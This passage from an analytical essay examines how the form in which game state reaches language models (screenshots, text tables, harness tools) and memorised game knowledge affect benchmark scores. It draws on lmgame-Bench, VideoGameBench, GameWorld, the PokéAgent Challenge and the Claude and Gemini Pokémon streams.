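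Extracted dialogue carries a further risk that models may have memorized it, because fans have published transcripts of popular games. In the memorization test mentioned earlier, *lmgame-Bench* had models write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations from the first two cases of Ace Attorney. It compared the results with the real scripts using Sentence-BERT, a program that turns passages into vectors that point in similar directions when the passages have similar meanings. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, with 1 meaning the same direction. The real scripts of the two cases score 0.599 against each other, which gives a baseline for different stories in the same style. o3's versions scored 0.863 and 0.904 against the originals, while o4-mini's scored 0.586 and 0.625, about the same as the baseline.

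The table shows the correlation between each model's total similarity over both cases and its game score, before and after the team changed the text.

| Version of the game | Models | Correlation with game score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 11 | 0.773 | 0.005 |
| Original text | 6 | 0.870 | 0.024 |
| Masked and paraphrased | 6 | 0.617 | 0.192 |

*lmgame-Bench* concludes that the correlation disappears after masking, but in the fair comparison, between the two groups of six, it falls only from 0.870 to 0.617. The 95% confidence interval around 0.617 runs from about −0.39 to 0.95, so the true correlation could have vanished or stayed the same.

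Masking was only part of the change. The team told the models to forget the game, but also asked them to give a cause, evidence and effect for every action, and to judge whether they were acting from memory. Any of these instructions could have changed the ranking. The new ranking correlated with ratings of the models' reasoning (r = −0.850, negative because first place is rank 1), but o3, one of the models being ranked, gave those ratings.

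The original correlation is also open to doubt, since a stronger model may both remember more and reason better. o1 had the highest game score (26) but only the fourth-highest similarity, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the third-highest similarity and scored 6. Still, several models could reproduce the substance of the script. A high score from extracted dialogue is therefore weak evidence of deduction unless the designer has also changed the story.

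Level layouts seem to be a smaller problem than dialogue. *lmgame-Bench* asked five models to describe the first level of Super Mario Bros. The closest description had a similarity of 0.753 to the correct one, which is lower than the 0.845 for a correct description of the next level.

Text makes masking easier because a harness can swap names in extracted dialogue before the model receives it, whereas on a screenshot the names are part of the picture. Park and colleagues use aliases for all the characters in Ace Attorney. But their prompt still calls the game an "Ace Attorney-style trial" and keeps the newspaper salesman who discovered the body, so a model trained on text about the first case could easily recognise it. If they left the original names on the screenshots, the picture would also contradict the text. This may be one reason GPT-4o did much worse in this game when they added a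 screenshot.

### Grid, list or prose

The same facts can be much easier to use in one format than in another. *lmgame-Bench* includes a controlled comparison in Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks and may move a block only if nothing is on top of it. With block 1 on block 3, block 3 on block 2 and block 2 on the table, the list format is [3, 0, 2]. Each number gives what the block in that place stands on, and 0 means the table. The character table draws the stack:

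```
|1|
|3|
|2|
```

Three blocks can form 13 arrangements. The test covered all 156 possible puzzles (13 × 12), each pairing a starting arrangement with a different goal. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of puzzles it solved.

| Condition | Prose | List | Character table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out its reasoning | 64.7 | 17.9 | 9.0 |
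| Answers directly | 34.0 | 17.3 | 12.8 |
| Writes out its reasoning, after training on Sokoban | 64.1 | 32.7 | 29.5 |

Prose was more than three times as successful as the list and seven times as successful as the character table. It suits this puzzle because it states outright which block is on which, the only thing the rules depend on. The result doesn't show that prose is the best format for every game, since in the earlier Sokoban example a sentence left out the size of the room.

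Part of the gap came from the model's unfamiliarity with the notation. After it trained on small Sokoban levels drawn as character grids, its score with the character table more than tripled, while its prose score barely changed. Writing out its reasoning nearly doubled the model's prose score but improved its score with the list only a little, perhaps because it first had to translate the numbers into relations. A current model might show much smaller gaps, but a designer who tests only one format can't tell whether a low score is due to the difficulty of the puzzle or of the notation.

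GVGAI-LLM is designed to leave some interpretation to the model. For example, a figure's symbol changes when the figure picks up a key, and the model has to infer what the change means. An entry such as "player, carrying key" would give the model that information directly.

Current models may find this step fairly easy. In Zelda, where the figure needs a key to leave the level, Gemini 3 Flash won 76% of its games and o3-mini 72%. GPT-4o mini won none, and across all 118 games it won about 10% of the time, with only half of its actions making a useful change to the grid or score. These figures reflect a combination of reading the grid, interpreting symbols and planning. To measure how much an unexplained symbol hurts performance, Li and colleagues would have to run the same levels with the new symbol named.

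The explanations also use up much of the token savings from a compact grid. With the rules, legend and instructions included, each step takes about 5,000 tokens for ordinary models and 8,000 for models that reason at length.

### A playtester that asks for screenshots

A harness can also let the agent decide when it needs a picture. Maniar and Banatt, of the game company Riot Games, built an agent called Buddy to test whether players can complete a game's quests. They tried it on Dogwood, an unpublished 3D role-playing game they had made for research, so no model could have learned the solution from a walkthrough.

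Buddy works mainly from the game state. It can request lists of nearby characters and items, its inventory, and its progress in a quest. Each action also returns a result, so if a wall blocks its path, Buddy learns that the walk failed and can try another route. Maniar and Banatt kept the search radius small so that Buddy has to explore, unlike a Minecraft agent that can locate buried ore.

Buddy can also take a screenshot or look at an image of the map. Maniar and Banatt consider it impractical to drop pictures entirely, because the state often isn't enough to tell what is happening on the screen. In their experience, the agent usually recognises when it needs to look, and takes screenshots in moderation when it gets stuck. Given only the goal of winning the game, it completed the main quest in runs of 45 minutes or more, at a median cost of $0.69 with the small model GPT-5.6 Luna. These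 runs, which skipped the fights, show that combining the state with screenshots works, but not how much the screenshots contributed.

Unlike a fixed table, this arrangement doesn't require the programmer to predict every visual detail that might matter. But an agent that takes a screenshot only when it is stuck can miss faults that don't block its progress. If a character is in the right place according to the game's data but doesn't appear on the screen, Buddy can walk up to it, talk to it and carry on without taking a screenshot.

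## Can models play from the screen alone?

The strongest models can now play some games, including very long ones, from screenshots alone. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed this way. A year earlier, *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on ten games under similar conditions, and none got further than one checkpoint in one game. But the FireRed run is weaker evidence of visual ability than it seems, because the model probably already knew the game's plot and map.

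### Why some designers refuse to convert

People play video games from the screen, and game makers design for that. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues chose games from the 1990s because these games require perception, spatial navigation and memory, which come easily to people and which few benchmarks had tested in models. An agent that receives coordinates can play without some of these abilities.

Their rules allow only raw frames and a basic description of the objectives and controls. They ban overlays and any extra information, whether it comes from the game's memory or from the visible screen. A harness therefore can't supply tables read from the game engine. It also can't draw grid lines on the screenshot or copy the dialogue out as text, even though neither reveals anything hidden.

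The objection to conversion is stronger for 3D games, where much of the world is out of view. In *PokeGym*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) complain of "privileged state leakage", meaning that many 3D tests give the agent coordinates or a symbolic version of the world, so it doesn't have to get this information from the screen. Suppose an agent at (10, 10) is facing south and has to talk to a hotel owner at (10, 40). If it has both positions, it can subtract one from the other to find that the owner is 30 units to the north. From the screen alone, it has to turn the camera, recognise the hotel, find the door and judge the distance. The coordinates save only part of this work, because they don't show the walls in between.

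Screenshots also give a model less information than a person gets. A player sees continuous movement and hears sounds, while the agent in VideoGameBench normally gets one frame half a second after each action. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't hear its character bump into a tree in the 2025 Pokémon stream. A low screen-only score can therefore be partly due to missing information.

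### VideoGameBench and its first scores

The test set has seven public games, including the shooter Doom II, Pokémon Crystal, Civilization and a racing game. Three more are secret and run on a private server, so that developers can't build agents specifically for them. Most of the games run in real time, and models often took so long to answer that the situation had changed before they acted. A second version, VideoGameBench Lite, uses three of the test games and pauses them while the model thinks.

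Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues measure progress from screen images, without reading the game's memory. They took images of checkpoints, such as the end of a level, from video walkthroughs and reduced each to a short fingerprint that is similar for similar images. An agent counts as reaching a checkpoint when a frame from its game has nearly the same fingerprint. Its score is how far into the walkthrough that checkpoint appears. The first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land is 4.8% of the way through, so an agent that reaches only that checkpoint across the ten games scores 0.48% overall.

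That was the top score, shared by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 0.09%, and the other four models scored zero. A zero means only that the model didn't reach the first checkpoint, but the team checked the runs by hand and found that no agent had got past the very beginning of a game. Pausing the game, as the Lite version does, helped a little. Three models reached the Kirby checkpoint, but none reached one in Doom II or Zelda.

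Three simple practice games help explain the low scores. Each has ten targets or levels, and the table shows the percentage of these that the model completed within 250 actions.

| Practice game | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click on a marker | 30 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Drag a marker along a path | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
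| Steer through a maze | 30 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 60 |

Claude and Gemini could locate a marker precisely enough to click on it every time, but they almost always failed to drag one along a visible path. One of the researchers completed all three games through the same interface, so the interface wasn't the obstacle. In the full games, some failures clearly began with a misread screen. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead. Other failures are harder to classify, such as in Zelda, where every model noticed that the exit was at the bottom of the room, then kept pressing "down" wherever the character stood. The models may have misjudged the character's position, or they may have read the screen correctly and failed to act on it.

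These models are now well over a year old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Scoring from the state without showing it

A benchmark can use the game's internal state to score an agent without showing that state to the agent. In the earlier notation, the agent receives *R(s)* while the scoring program reads *s*. The score is exact, and the agent still has to find everything on the screen.

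Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, do this with 34 browser games and 170 tasks. They added code to each game that reports about seven variables, such as coordinates, lives or coins, to the scoring program. The agent gets screenshots, the rules and a record of its recent turns. It acts either with raw mouse and keyboard commands or with named actions, such as "jump", which fixed code turns into key presses. The game pauses while the model thinks, and each task allows 100 actions. Progress is

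(best score reached − starting score) / (target score − starting score),

limited to between 0 and 100%. An agent that has to collect ten coins, collects six, loses its last life and then collects two more has made 60% progress but has not succeeded.

The table compares the best progress made by any of the 18 combinations of model and control method with the progress of two students, a novice who had never seen the games and an expert who had studied the rules and practised.

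| Genre | Best agent (%) | Novice (%) | Expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 56.2 | 63.1 | 77.1 |
| Runner | 55.6 | 72.0 | 87.8 |
| Platformer | 41.2 | 65.6 | 88.0 |
| Arcade | 33.5 | 55.5 | 73.9 |
| Simulation | 21.1 | 62.0 | 86.0 |
| All games | 41.9 | 64.1 | 82.6 |

The best agent overall, Gemini 3 Flash, completed only 21.2% of the tasks, while the novice completed 55.3%. Agents came closest to the novice in puzzles such as 2048 and Minesweeper, where the board stays still and timing rarely matters. They were furthest behind in simulations, which include a 3D shooter and a shop to manage. This suggests that reading a simple board was no longer the main difficulty. But one novice is a weak baseline, and the results include no random player, so it's unclear how much progress an agent could make by luck.

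Named actions, which let the model act without working out exact clicks and keys, made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 39.3% progress with them and 38.3% with raw controls.

*PokeGym*, which uses the 3D game Pokémon Legends: Z-A, separates scoring from observation in the same way. Its scoring program searches the emulator's memory for the map, the character's coordinates and the state of each quest. A navigation task succeeds when the coordinates fall inside a set area, but the agent never receives them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that getting physically stuck, for instance against a wall, was a bigger obstacle than high-level planning. Weaker models often didn't notice that they were stuck, while stronger ones noticed but couldn't get free. In a later version of the paper, with different tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 37.2% of the time by itself and 60.2% with a harness tuned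 over repeated attempts. Without the harness's visual component, success fell to 39.8%.

The game's internal state can still affect how an agent plays. In AtariBench, the model received notices when it had lost a life. GameWorld's harness also uses internal state, waiting for a signal that the game is ready before the agent's first turn, but this is harmless because it reveals nothing about the position. If a developer runs many attempts and keeps the harness settings that score best, the internal state used for scoring gradually begins to shape how the agent plays, even though it never appears in a prompt.

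Keeping the scoring separate from what the agent sees also lets a designer change the agent's input without changing how the test is scored. *VeriWorld* (2026) gives agents different information on the same 3D tasks while keeping the goal, the available actions and the scoring program fixed.

### Claude Fable 5 in Pokémon FireRed

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a time-lapse video of the model playing FireRed from start to finish. According to the caption, it used only raw screenshots, "with no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information". Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with additional tools. Anthropic calls the harness minimal and vision-only, but did not publish its code, the cost, or the number of steps or attempts.

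It also did not describe the model's memory during the run. The model almost certainly had some, because a full playthrough produces far more screenshots than fit in its context, the text and images it can consider at once. The launch page discusses notes the model keeps in files, but in connection with a different game, Slay the Spire.

An independent blogger, qingze, tried to reproduce the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, using a harness of about 800 lines of code. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot, enlarged to twice its size, and the text of its own notes. It could press buttons or rewrite the notes, which started blank. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history, including the images, with a summary written by the model. In the prompt, qingze gave no advice about Pokémon and told the model not to rely on what it remembered of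 the games. The model played a Chinese fan translation of FireRed.

In a single run on 13 July 2026, Fable 5 chose its first Pokémon by turn 72, reached the city with the first gym by turn 1,381 and won the first of the eight badges by turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40. The run reached its 2,000-turn limit on the next route. The replication confirms that the model can make steady progress under these conditions, but not that it can finish the game.

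qingze describes the game as running in real time while the model thought, but this conflicts with other details in the post. The session lasted six hours and 45 minutes, while the game's own clock advanced only about 19 minutes, and the prompt told the model that the game moves only when it acts. The game was probably standing still most of the time. This matters little in Pokémon, where battles wait for the player's choice. The cost estimate is also doubtful. qingze expects a full playthrough to take tens of thousands of turns, but at 19 minutes of game time per 2,000 turns, a 25-hour game would take about 158,000 turns and cost roughly $5,800.

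### What the model already knew

The model's written reasoning in the replication suggests that it already knew parts of the game. At turn 78, it noted that its rival would pick Charmander and that it should later collect Oak's Parcel from a shop in Viridian City. The game didn't mention the parcel until turn 219. On a later route, the model identified an ordinary opponent as a character from FireRed and tried to recall his team. The text on the screen was Chinese, but the model used the English names of places and people in its notes.

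The mistakes qingze lists look more like forgetting than misreading the screen. The model retested walls it had already tested, took detours and reread menus. qingze concludes that the model navigated mostly from prior knowledge of the game and used the screen to carry out each step. The prompt's instruction not to rely on memory didn't prevent this, and probably no instruction could, since the model needs prior knowledge even to recognise a menu or a health bar.

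As a control, qingze ran the same model and harness on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, which the model knew in less detail. In 763 turns and three fresh starts, it never got across one early route. qingze argues that only the model's memory of the game can explain the difference, because the same model looked at both screens. But Crystal, a Game Boy Color game, has different artwork and 40% fewer pixels than FireRed on the Game Boy Advance. The model understood that it could jump down the route's ledges but not climb them. It searched for gaps without finding a way through, and may have failed to see one. One run of each game isn't enough to tell whether the model failed because it remembered Crystal less well or because the screen was harder to read.

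Memorised knowledge can also cause perception errors. When qingze ran a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same version of Crystal, the model identified its location as Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, a place from an earlier Pokémon game.

Before building the harness, qingze examined nine of the better-known open-source projects in which language models play Pokémon. Only one gave the model nothing but screenshots, and that project had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Some projects that claimed their model saw only the screen also put coordinates and a map number from the emulator's memory into every prompt. In another, the model never received the screenshot. A project's own description is therefore poor evidence of what its model saw, and the reliable check is to read the prompt that the harness sends.

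### Games that models know less well

A fairer test of vision would use a game that the model can't have memorised. VideoGameBench's secret games only partly do this, because guides to almost every game are online and a model may have learned from them. For *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) chose two fan-made Pokémon games with new regions and very little documentation. Leading models answered questions about Pokémon Red almost perfectly, but correctly answered fewer than 30% of questions about how to advance in the fan-made games. An agent with a visual memory and several levels of planning failed to obtain its first Pokémon in either fan-made game.

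The other part of the benchmark has 500 short tasks from ten official games, such as unlocking a door or using a bomb to activate a switch. According to the *GameBoyWorlds* project page, there is "no observation engineering", meaning that agents get plain frames and press the console's buttons. The scoring program also compares frames with the expected result. However, after every button press, the harness has the model describe how the screen changed and keeps that text in the model's history.

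Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, completing 49.3% of tasks. GPT-5 mini completed 84% of tasks in Bomberman Pocket, but no model completed more than 22% in the detective series Deja Vu. Models handled menus fairly well but often failed to walk up to a person or object and interact with it. Ashok and colleagues used an AI coding tool to sort Gemini's failures and checked some of its labels by hand. Common causes included imprecise perception, poor alignment with objects on the screen and bad timing. Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are smaller, cheaper models, although the paper calls them "frontier" models, so their scores don't show how Fable 5 would do.

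### Do models still see too poorly?

Poor vision is no longer a good general reason to keep the screen from the strongest models. The clearest evidence comes from *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games whose rules the player has to discover. The official harness supplies each frame as a 64-by-64 grid of numbers representing colours. *VISTA* replaced the grid with a picture and then improved the harness in steps. The score compares the model's number of actions with that of first-time human players, and the maximum is 100.

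| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official, with text grids | 13.33 |
| Official, with pictures | 47.32 |
| Plus longer limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| Plus one continuous conversation | 65.82 |
| Plus notes | 70.05 |
| Plus stored frames that the model can reopen and enlarge | 94.10 |
| Plus exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.00 |

In the official harness, the model scored more than three times as high with pictures as with text, but this doesn't show that it reads pictures better. When Han and colleagues put text grids into the finished harness, the model did about as well as with pictures and needed only slightly more actions. A text grid takes about 4,000 tokens, 13 times as many as a picture, so text may have done badly in the official harness mainly because it left less room for the history. The text version used 71.9 million tokens per game and the picture version 30.7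 million, which reverses the usual argument that text is cheaper.

The jump from 70.05 to 94.10 matters more for screen-only tests. The same model scored higher once it could look at an earlier frame again or enlarge part of one, so a low score from a harness that shows each frame only once may underestimate what a model can see. The last step is less purely visual, because reading out exact colours recovers part of the text grid. It would also break VideoGameBench's rules, even though all the information comes from the screen.

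With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored the novice player in GameWorld, where the best agent in April had been 22 points behind the novice. It also beat the human median on ten other browser games. Han and colleagues caution that the models came out after these public games and may have been trained on them.

Even the strongest models still have trouble with some pictures. When the team redrew the ARC-AGI-3 games in 3D, the score fell from 99.00 to 84.12. On 39 puzzles that involve tracing a line or a path through a maze, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 63.2% correctly with the harness and 41.0% without it. In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs on questions from games, robotics, web browsing and other agent tasks. They likewise found that most errors came from misreading the screen or losing track of how it changed, rather than from later reasoning.

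The old objection still holds for some smaller models in games such as GridProbe's Sokoban, but in GameBoyWorlds, small models completed enough tasks from the screen for their scores to be informative.

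## Can scores be compared when models saw the game in different forms?

If two models saw a game in different forms, their scores can't rank them unless someone has also measured how the difference in input affects each model's score. In May 2025, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue while Claude was still partway through the nearly identical Pokémon Red, and Google employees promoted the run as a win for Gemini. But the two harnesses supplied different information and tools, and neither model had played with the other's harness.

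### What the Claude and Gemini streams supplied

David Hershey of Anthropic set up a live stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red. A software engineer with no ties to Google then started a similar stream with Gemini. The Gemini stream's description page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), describes its harness as of June 2025. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Pokémon competition for AI agents, briefly summarizes the Claude stream's harness.

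| | Claude stream | Gemini stream |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Screenshot with coordinates | Screenshot with a grid, from a version of the game with newer graphics |
| Facts read from memory | Location, walkable squares, the player's Pokémon | Position, the player's Pokémon, map details, labels for obstacles |
| Map | No text minimap | Text minimap that fills in as Gemini explores |
| Finding a route | A tool that walks to a chosen square on the screen | Gemini plans the route itself or asks a second copy of Gemini |
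| Other help | Notes kept in files | A critic and a helper for boulder puzzles, both copies of Gemini |

Both harnesses began with a screenshot, drew coordinates or a grid over it, and read facts from the emulator's memory, so neither tested the model on the screen alone. Only the Gemini harness labelled individual squares. Small trees that the player can cut down block some paths in these games, and they look much like ordinary trees. Claude had to recognise them in the picture, while Gemini received a text label.

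The text minimap also showed which squares Gemini had explored, so Gemini could tell where it hadn't been without having to remember. Claude had to rely on its notes for anything beyond the current screen.

Claude had the better tool for short walks. It could name a square on the screen and ordinary code would move the character there, but it couldn't name a square off the screen, so it had to find its own way through a large maze. Gemini's pathfinder was another copy of the model that simulated a search algorithm in its reasoning, and it could plan a route across any explored part of the map.

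Gemini seems to have relied very little on the picture. According to Google DeepMind's own report, quoted in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro "struggled to utilize the raw pixels" of the Game Boy screen. The harness therefore copied text from memory into the prompt. The article adds that, with this context and its tools, Gemini didn't need to see the screen. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue* lists visual navigation among the skills the game requires, but Gemini's completion of the game is weak evidence of that skill.

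The two streamers had different aims, both reasonable, which led them to give their models different inputs. The developer of the Gemini stream thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to find out how far a model could get with the right tools. He defended the minimap by arguing that people build a mental map as they play, which models couldn't yet do by themselves. Hershey apparently worried more about giving too much help, because a sufficiently elaborate harness would turn the game into a test of the harness.

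### Why badges did not rank the models

A player of Pokémon Red or Blue earns eight badges on the way to the end of the game, so the number of badges is a natural measure of progress. In April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude, in about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's 215,000.

Write *S*(model, harness) for the progress a model makes with a given harness, and call the harnesses C (Claude's) and G (Gemini's). The streams measured only *S*(Claude, C) and *S*(Gemini, G). The difference between them is a sum of two parts:

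*S*(Gemini, G) − *S*(Claude, C) = [*S*(Gemini, G) − *S*(Claude, G)] + [*S*(Claude, G) − *S*(Claude, C)]

The first bracket is Gemini's advantage over Claude when both use Gemini's harness, and the second is what Claude would gain by switching to that harness. Nobody measured *S*(Claude, G), so either bracket could account for Gemini's whole lead. Gemini could even have been the weaker player, if its harness would have raised Claude's score by more than that lead.

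Other problems also made the runs hard to compare. Gemini's developer kept changing the harness during the first run, and added the boulder helper for puzzles near the end of the game. He says he avoided specific hints, except for telling Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He then started a second run without interventions. Each stream also included very few playthroughs, and a single wrong turn in a cave could delay a model by days.

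*Gemini Plays Pokemon* includes the request "Please don't consider this a benchmark". Its developer points out that the models have different tools and receive different information.

Claude has since finished Pokémon Red too, after more than a year of attempts. *On getting unstuck* credits better memory and spatial reasoning in newer models, but also additions to the harness, such as a way to save screenshots for later. Claude's progress therefore can't be attributed to the newer models alone.

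### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues wanted to replace such comparisons with a standard test. They object that earlier Pokémon projects did not separate the harness from the model, so nobody could tell whether a success came from the model, the agent's design or built-in assumptions that made the screen easier to read. One project reported that GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 "steps", and another reported that Claude took 35,000 "actions" to complete a small part of it, but the projects had no shared definition of either word.

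They describe each system by five things: what it receives about the game state, its tools, its memory, how it gets feedback on its decisions, and any training for the task. This checklist is useful, but their own entries show that it is hard to apply. Because a harness keeps changing, its description needs an exact date. They list a notepad among Gemini's memory aids and date their descriptions to about mid-2025, but the Gemini stream's page from June 2025 mentions written notes only as a future idea. They also say that the streams had no explicit mechanism for evaluating the model's decisions, but the same page describes a critic that reviewed Gemini's play every 25 turns.

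In the challenge's speedrunning track, agents play Pokémon Emerald and have to defeat the first gym leader as quickly as possible, passing 15 milestones on the way. They receive screenshots and limited information from the game state, such as the species, levels and health of their Pokémon. The game keeps running while a model thinks, so slow models lose time. According to the main text, this information excludes items, moving obstacles and the state of puzzles so that perception remains difficult. But the paper's comparison of systems lists the map and the player's bag among the inputs of its own agent.

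The most useful results come from changing one part at a time. Karten and colleagues ran five models with the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash reached the end of the route in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. This gap is due to the models, including their speed as well as their decisions, or to how well each one suits the harness. Gemini 3 Pro was slower than Gemini 3 Flash but needed fewer actions, so their ranking reverses if the benchmark counts actions instead of hours.

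The team also compared its harness with general-purpose coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. These agents received the same kinds of information (screenshot, map, Pokémon and bag) and could also use a pathfinding tool. They lost track of their progress over thousands of decisions, although they ran on the same kinds of models that succeeded with the Pokémon harness. Because the models saw much the same information in both cases, the difference must come mostly from other parts of the harness, such as how it stores memories and checks whether the agent has completed a goal. Two scores can therefore be incomparable even when the models saw the same information.

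Without any harness, models completed effectively 0% of the route. Karten and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that a harness is a prerequisite for any progress, but three months later Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had finished FireRed from screenshots with a minimal harness. The 0% result also doesn't isolate the effect of the text about the game state, because the harness added memory, planning and tools at the same time. To isolate that effect, the team would have to remove the map and the other text while leaving everything else in place.

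Results from the public competition are harder to interpret than those from the five-model test because entrants could build their own systems. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries completed the route.

| Team | Time | Kind of agent | Information about the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatz | 40:13 | Neural network trained from scripts that a language model wrote | Game state, with a VLM for extra visual details |
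| Hamburg PokéRunners | 1:14:43 | Neural network trained by trial and error | Small grey screenshots, location and exact coordinates |
| Anthonys | 1:29:17 | Language model with a harness | Walkable squares read from memory |
| Deepest | 2:04:29 | Language model with a harness | Only the squares it had already explored |

Anthonys finished 35 minutes ahead of Deepest, but Anthonys could plan routes on a map taken from memory, while Deepest deliberately did without one. Deepest's harness instead included a guidebook for each milestone and pictures of the buildings it had to find. The ranking is valid as a ranking of complete systems, but it doesn't show which team had the better language model. Karten and colleagues also say that the results reflect model and harness together.

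### Jev and the list of choices

An agent can also receive part of the decision along with the observation. In September 2026, a developer announced that an AI model called Jev had beaten Pokémon Red in less than a week. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes Jev as a decision model, not a language model. Jev only picked from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. The headline contrasts Jev's run with chatbots that had stalled for months.

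In an emulated game, the easiest way to build a list of choices is to read the game's memory and work out what the player can do next. Whoever writes that code decides what counts as a choice, and the model doesn't have to find a door on the screen or even know that there is one.

This help can greatly improve an agent's chance of making the right move. Suppose the right move is to walk ten squares down a corridor to a door. A Game Boy has eight buttons, so an agent that presses them at random has about a one in a billion chance (1/8¹⁰) of making the ten correct presses in a row. If the harness offers five choices and one of them is "go to the door", an agent that picks at random has a one in five chance, and the harness carries out the walk.

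Jev also had help with choosing. Mathiesen writes on the project's page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line advertises a guidance product from Mathiesen's company, but it is also a reason for caution about the result. The run shows that Jev, the list and the coaching together can finish the game. To measure Jev's contribution, someone would have to give the same lists and coaching to an agent that picks at random, and then to a language model. If the random agent also got far, the lists would account for most of Jev's success.

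### Candy Crush as a test of rankings

In Orak's Stardew Valley test, the leading model changed when the input did. *lmgame-Bench* lets us compare whole rankings, because ten models played Candy Crush both from screenshots and with the harness. Each score is the number of sweets cleared, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation.

| Model | Screenshot | Rank | Harness | Rank | Rank difference, squared |
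|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 177.3 ± 64.9 | 1 | 416.3 ± 6.8 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 126.3 ± 69.1 | 2 | 484.0 ± 53.7 | 3 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 110.7 ± 49.7 | 3 | 487.3 ± 198.0 | 2 | 1 |
| o3 (one run) | 106.0 | 4 | 647.0 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 101.0 ± 120.2 | 5 | 182.0 ± 28.7 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.7 ± 36.1 | 6 | 334.7 ± 65.5 | 5 | 1 |
| o1 (one run) | 90.0 | 7 | 159.0 | 7 | 0 |
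| GPT-4o | 59.0 ± 54.6 | 8 | 147.3 ± 53.4 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.3 ± 41.4 | 9 | 128.7 ± 57.2 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.0 ± 18.1 | 10 | 106.0 ± 53.4 | 10 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* models and a rank difference of *d* for each, the formula is

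ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 22)/(10 × 99) = 0.87.

Despite the high correlation, the top four models finish in reverse order. From screenshots, the order is Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini, o3, and with the harness it is exactly reversed. The correlation is high because the same four models lead in both conditions and the bottom four keep the same ranks. Either ranking would separate strong models from weak ones, but which model comes out best would depend on the ranking used.

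Even this reversal may be partly luck. From screenshots, Gemini beat o3 by 71 sweets, but o3 played only one game. If o3's scores vary about as much as Gemini's, the standard error of that difference is about 75, so the lead could easily be chance. With the harness, o3 beat Gemini by 231, again in a single game. That lead is real if o3's scores vary as little as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (53.7), but if they vary as much as o4-mini's (198), a game that far above Gemini's average would not be unusual. Second-place o4-mini and third-place Claude 3.7 Sonnet are only 3.3 sweets apart.

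The screenshot ranking is also weak because eight of its ten models did worse than random play.

The harness also switched on memory, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to the table alone. With only the table, o4-mini cleared just 32 sweets, so it might have ranked near the bottom if the benchmark had not added memory. o3 may also have benefited from reading its own reflections.

The ranking changes more in other games. The same calculation for the same ten models gives 0.75 in 2048, 0.53 in Tetris and 0.07 in Super Mario Bros. In Mario, a model's rank without the harness barely predicts its rank with it. Mario scores vary a lot between runs, so some of that disagreement would have appeared even if the team had repeated the test with the same input.

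### Comparing across inputs, and trying to correct for them

Candy Crush also shows how comparing two models' scores can mislead when the scores come from different conditions, as in the Pokémon streams. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 416.3 with the harness and 177.3 from screenshots, while o3 scored 647.0 with the harness and 106.0 from screenshots. If one laboratory had published only Gemini's harness score and another only o3's screenshot score, Gemini would look almost four times as good. If they had swapped conditions, o3 would look almost four times as good.

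Correcting for this requires testing each model both with and without the harness, because one model's gain can't be used to adjust another model's score. Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't work because o1 gained 69 sweets and o3 gained 541. Multiplying by a fixed factor doesn't work either, because GPT-4.1's score rose to 1.8 times its screenshot score and o3's rose to 6.1 times.

### Four comparisons and what each input permits

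Two models are easiest to compare when both receive the same input, and that input determines what the comparison measures. If both receive a table read from the game engine, their scores show which one plays better from a correct description. If both receive screenshots, the scores show which is better at reading the screen and playing combined. If a VLM writes one description for both models, they can still be compared, but the VLM's mistakes affect the scores.

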